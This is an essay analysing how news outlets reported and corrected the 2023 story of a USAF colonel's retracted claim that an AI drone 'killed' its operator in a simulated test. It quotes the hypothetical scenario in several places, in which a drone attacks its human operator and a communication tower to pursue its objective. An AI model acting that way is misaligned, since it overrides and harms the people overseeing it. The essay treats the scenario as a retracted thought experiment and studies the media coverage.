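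At 8:37 p.m. on 1 June, Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline and "killed" in the first paragraph, and added details to make clear that no real person had died. If the times are Eastern, the headline had appeared without quotation marks for at least two and three-quarter hours, because a Twitter user was already citing the article at 5:48 p.m. The change addressed a common mistake on Twitter, where many people shared the story without the word "simulation". Vice did not correct the larger error, that a simulation had taken place, because the Air Force had not yet denied running one. The same update corrected an unrelated statement that a judge, rather than a lawyer, had used ChatGPT for a court filing.

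Vice changed the story and the headline again at 12:55 a.m., after the Air Force's denial, and at 7:30 a.m., after the Royal Aeronautical Society passed on Hamilton's retraction. The headline then became "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". The new first sentence was clearer, reporting that Hamilton now said the Air Force had never run this kind of test, "in a computer simulation or otherwise".

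Further down, the corrected article still includes Sam Altman's warning to Congress, the paperclip maximizer and the paper that called a world-ending catastrophe "likely". Anyone who read to the end saw the same warnings as readers the night before. Vice almost certainly wrote those paragraphs for the first version, and they probably remain only because nobody removed them.

Vice could not correct the screenshots people had already taken of its page. In *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, Dillard (2023) examined an Instagram post from 2 June that showed the original headline, without quotation marks. The post was still up on 6 June, four days after Vice last changed the headline.

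### Old and new headlines

Other newsrooms also replaced their headlines. Fox News' new headline, *Air Force pushes back on claim*, is much more cautious than its first, which Channel 4 recorded in its fact-check. The table gives the opening words of both.

| Outlet | First headline | Revised headline |
|---|---|---|
| Vice | AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test | USAF Official Says He "Misspoke" About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test |
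| The Guardian | AI-controlled US military drone "kills" its operator in simulated test | US air force denies running simulation in which AI drone "killed" operator |
| Fox News | US military AI drone simulation kills operator before being told it is bad | Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator |

The Guardian's revised headline is the clearest of the three because it reports the denial of the simulation itself. Vice's could mislead someone who read only the headline, since an official can misspeak about a test that really took place. All three still mention a drone, a killing and an operator. This is hard to avoid in a correction, but someone skimming the news on Friday would have seen much the same words as on Thursday.

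Insider's first headline was milder than Vice's, describing the drone as trying to attack its operator "in a US military simulation", and Davis's report included the Air Force's denial. Some outlets left their headlines unchanged. Task & Purpose, for example, put the correction in the body of its article but kept a headline in which the Air Force "said" that a drone had killed its operator. The War Zone rewrote its headline to include the words "thought experiment", but the page's web address still includes "went full terminator". The article's first paragraph still has Hamilton telling the original story in the present tense, and the retraction follows in the second.

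The car site Jalopnik published a new article, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, in which it included itself among the outlets that had picked up Hamilton's comments. Few others acknowledged their own part so directly.

Corrections were slower to reach outlets that had taken the story second-hand. *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?*, a fact-check by SEE Check in south-eastern Europe, examined a report by the Serbian broadcaster RTS that relied on The Guardian. RTS attributed the quotations to Hamilton's "blog", although they came from the society's post, and repeated that the Air Force had not commented. Readers of a copy like this would not see the changes The Guardian later made to its own page. The denial was also reported second-hand. Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023)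 cited The Guardian's report of a statement made to Insider.

### "Taken out of context" or "mis-spoke"

The Air Force and its colonel, Hamilton, gave different explanations. In a statement to Insider, quoted by Dillard, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation and said it was committed to using AI ethically. She added that it appeared Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

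A fuller version has a sentence between those two: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Vice, The War Zone and Full Fact all quote it, and Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) dates it to 2 June. Insider may have cut the sentence. If Stefanek added it later, it clarified her shorter statement, which ruled out an Air Force simulation but left open whether somebody else had run one, because an anecdote is usually about something that happened.

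In the society's notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that the thought experiment had come from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He added that the example, though hypothetical, illustrated "the real-world challenges posed by AI-powered capability" and was why the service was committed to developing AI ethically.

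Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* put the two explanations in a single sentence without noting that they differed on who was at fault. If reporters had distorted Hamilton's remarks by cutting them, he would have had little reason to say he had chosen his words badly.

Hamilton's explanation fits the record better. The society's post quoted him at length, including the words "We were training it in simulation", and in the published statements Stefanek did not identify any missing context that would change the meaning of his words. Before the retraction, the society had also told Vice that Hamilton was describing a "simulated test" with simulated targets, so his hosts had understood him as the press did. On 14 June, twelve days after Hamilton accepted the blame, an Air Force spokesperson still told DefenseScoop that the service had clarified his statement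 "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred".

Some of the reporting was inaccurate, including some that came with the correction. Robinson and Bridgewater had written that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" receive its mission, meaning that this happened in the test. Defense One, reporting the denial, wrote that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test", and Forever Wars, a newsletter by the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman, wrote that he had spoken of a "simulated test he saw". Both seem to have misread the sentence. The mistake presented Hamilton as an eyewitness, which would make his retraction harder to believe.

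### The source of the thought experiment

Nobody seems to have publicly established who devised the scenario. Full Fact wrote that it had no further details about the thought experiment or its source outside the military. The War Zone said it was still seeking information about the context.

Other accounts of the scenario's origin are hard to reconcile. Michael Horowitz of the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it was an example of the Department of Defense "taking safety seriously", although outsiders had devised the exercise. Both descriptions could be true if the idea came from elsewhere and Air Force staff then discussed it, but neither Horowitz nor Hamilton said so. Improve the News, which sets competing accounts of a story side by side, traced the scenario to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer in *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator*. That idea may have come from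 Vice, which had compared the two. Neither Hamilton nor Stefanek mentioned Bostrom in their statements.

Hamilton could have settled the question, but he does not appear to have given a fuller account. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* said he was on a "retraction tour" of news outlets, but the outlets printed the same few sentences from him, which looks more like one prepared statement than a series of interviews. When DefenseScoop asked to interview him, the Air Force sent its remark about inaccurate reporting.

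In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduced a podcast interview with Hamilton for the Air Force's Airman Magazine. He complained that the arts and social media often show AIs that "violently express their angst against their creators", which is how many people took the drone story. His introduction doesn't mention that story, and it is undated, so the interview may have come before the London talk.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the silence was a mistake. He told DefenseScoop that the Air Force should let Hamilton sit down with 20 reporters from defence publications and explain how the military tests AI, though he doubted it would. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, said the department's instinct was often to "put up this defensive shield". He usually found that unhelpful but understood why officials had done it here, after a colonel trying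 to make a point about AI safety had worded it imprecisely.

### The fact-checks

Four fact-checks treated the story as false or unsupported, but with different degrees of confidence. Tuquero rated the claim "False" in PolitiFact's fact-check, published on 5 June, and Dillard answered it with "No, that's not true". Channel 4 was more careful, noting that it had no access to the military's internal documents and could not check every simulation the military had run. It concluded that there was no evidence for this one and "strong evidence" against it. Full Fact also said that it could not verify what the Air Force or its partners had done.

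Their caution was reasonable because all four relied mainly on the same two people. Stefanek spoke for the Air Force, which had an obvious interest in denying the story, and Hamilton still worked for it. Channel 4 gave the best reason to accept the denial anyway, which is that Hamilton was the only source for the claim and had retracted it.

None of the fact-checks mentions the extinction statement or any other warning about AI and human survival. Channel 4 came closest, writing that Hamilton's account had understandably "ignited fears", but these were fears about AI in the military. The omission means little, since a fact-checker can say whether an event happened without describing the public mood, but it does show that the story could by then be told without the warnings.

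Ordinary news reports had more room for background. Fox News did not mention extinction in its report of the denial, but ended by saying that AI was becoming part of nearly every aspect of the modern world. It also included a link about an AI-flown military jet with the question "should you be worried?"

Defense One's report of the denial ends with a sentence that begins "While the Air Force denies the existence of this specific test" and goes on to mention the industry leaders who had recently signed a letter warning of a "risk of extinction". This is among the clearest signs that the week's news affected how journalists reported the correction. Defense One wrote the article to report the denial, so the warning was not left over from an earlier version, as it probably was at Vice. The word "while" also suggests that, given the letter, the absence of one test is small comfort. The BBC and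 the Express Tribune also included AI warnings in their reports of the denial, but Fox News, the Daily Beast and the fact-checks did not.

### Doubts about the denial

Some writers reported the denial as though it might not be true. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone DIDN’T Try to Kill* reported Hamilton's retraction accurately, but "Now Claims" and the capitalized "DIDN’T" suggest disbelief. Its subheading also said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" when he outlined "the creepy test results", although there had been no test. The Blaze's *Air Force denies allegations that AI-drone 'killed' its human operator in simulation* called the story "allegations", which normally implies an accuser, although it came from the Air Force's own chief of AI testing.

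The War Zone gave a more serious reason to doubt the denial. After Insider published Stefanek's statement, The War Zone noted that she spoke for Air Force headquarters at the Pentagon, and that her office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, perhaps one run entirely in software. It had asked the 96th Test Wing at Eglin about the matter and had not heard back. This doubt was reasonable while the denial came only from headquarters, but Hamilton commanded a group within that wing and was well placed to know what it had run, so his retraction largely resolved the doubt. The War Zone added the retraction near the top of its article and left the earlier doubt at the bottom.

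Gizmodo went further and raised the possibility of a cover-up, though it conceded there was no evidence of one. Its other criticism, that Hamilton had never said what kind of simulation it was or which program it belonged to, was sounder, but those missing details are a reason to distrust the original story more than the denial. Improve the News included a narrative with the self-contradictory claim that "a very similar hypothetical drone attack did happen". The narrative then cited the attack on the communication tower as though it came from "another report" at the summit, but that attack was the second half of Hamilton's own story, so his retraction covered it too.

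Boing Boing's *USAF colonel changes his story about simulated AI drone murder* (2023) treated the matter as a joke. It offered its earlier post to "future historians of the AI apocalypse" who might want Hamilton's words from before the drones "got to him". The joke relied on readers' familiarity with the idea of an AI apocalypse, which they would have been hearing about that week but could also have known from *Terminator*.

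None of these writers cited the extinction statement as a reason to doubt the Air Force. The War Zone's article discusses the March open letter, but its doubts were about what headquarters could know. Gizmodo blamed general confusion about AI. In these reports, distrust of the military weakened the denial more than fear of extinction did.

### "A plausible outcome"

Hamilton retracted his claim that the event had happened but still called the result a "plausible outcome", so people could keep telling the story as a warning. Even Tuquero, who rated the claim false, noted in her summary that Hamilton considered the scenario possible.

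Ackerman made the fullest argument of this kind in Forever Wars. He accepted that the simulation had probably not taken place, and thought a real death would have been impossible to hide for long, but wrote that the denial "misses the point". He said Pentagon policy depends on keeping a human "in the loop", so that a person always makes the decision to use lethal force. If a machine can push that person out, he argued, the rule is "window dressing". He added that competition with China gives the Pentagon and its contractors a reason to keep putting AI into weapons anyway. He thought a system that fails in an ordinary way, like a self-driving car that brakes when it changes lanes, was a more likely danger than Skynet.

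The main strength of Ackerman's argument is that it does not depend on the simulation having happened. But he moved quickly from a scenario that might occur to the conclusion that the policy is empty. A human in the loop can still be a real safeguard if the drone cannot fire without that person's approval. His point about ordinary failures is stronger because it does not require a drone to attack its own side.

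Ackerman did not mention the extinction statement either, though he addressed the argument around it. He agreed with Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, that corporate control of AI is a present danger which people should not ignore by "making up Terminator scenarios", but he wanted the military danger to be discussed as well. He thought talk of catastrophe hindered that discussion more than it helped, because it made a practical problem with weapons sound like a film.

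### After the correction

Shanahan told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is "far, far harder" than publishing one. He said newspapers usually bury retractions in small print, but this time several retractions came out very quickly. He found that helpful, but added, "I think the damage was done." Emelia Probasco, the former Navy officer, worried that the way the story had spread could complicate the Pentagon's efforts to show it was proceeding cautiously.

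Neither of them measured the damage, but the correction apparently did not reach everyone. A Reuters fact-check that Dunya News carried on 11 June reported that people were still sharing the story after the clarification. They may have missed the correction or not believed it.

When Stratton and Kehrt retold the story later in 2023, they opened with a dramatized account in which the drone "soon realized" that its operator stood in the way. They explained only afterward that the Air Force had called the scenario a thought exercise. They used the false version to draw readers in, though they did not present the simulation as real. Retellings since 2024 are largely undocumented.

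Some of the original pages were still online in 2026. On his blog, Willison (2023) had put his correction inside the extract from the society's post, directly after the attack on the operator, so anyone reading the extract would also read the correction. It was still there in November 2026. In 2026, the technology site TweakTown still had the headline *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which leaves out the simulation and describes a death that even Hamilton's first account did not include. The Air Force's denial comes further down the page, after the description of the drone destroying the tower.
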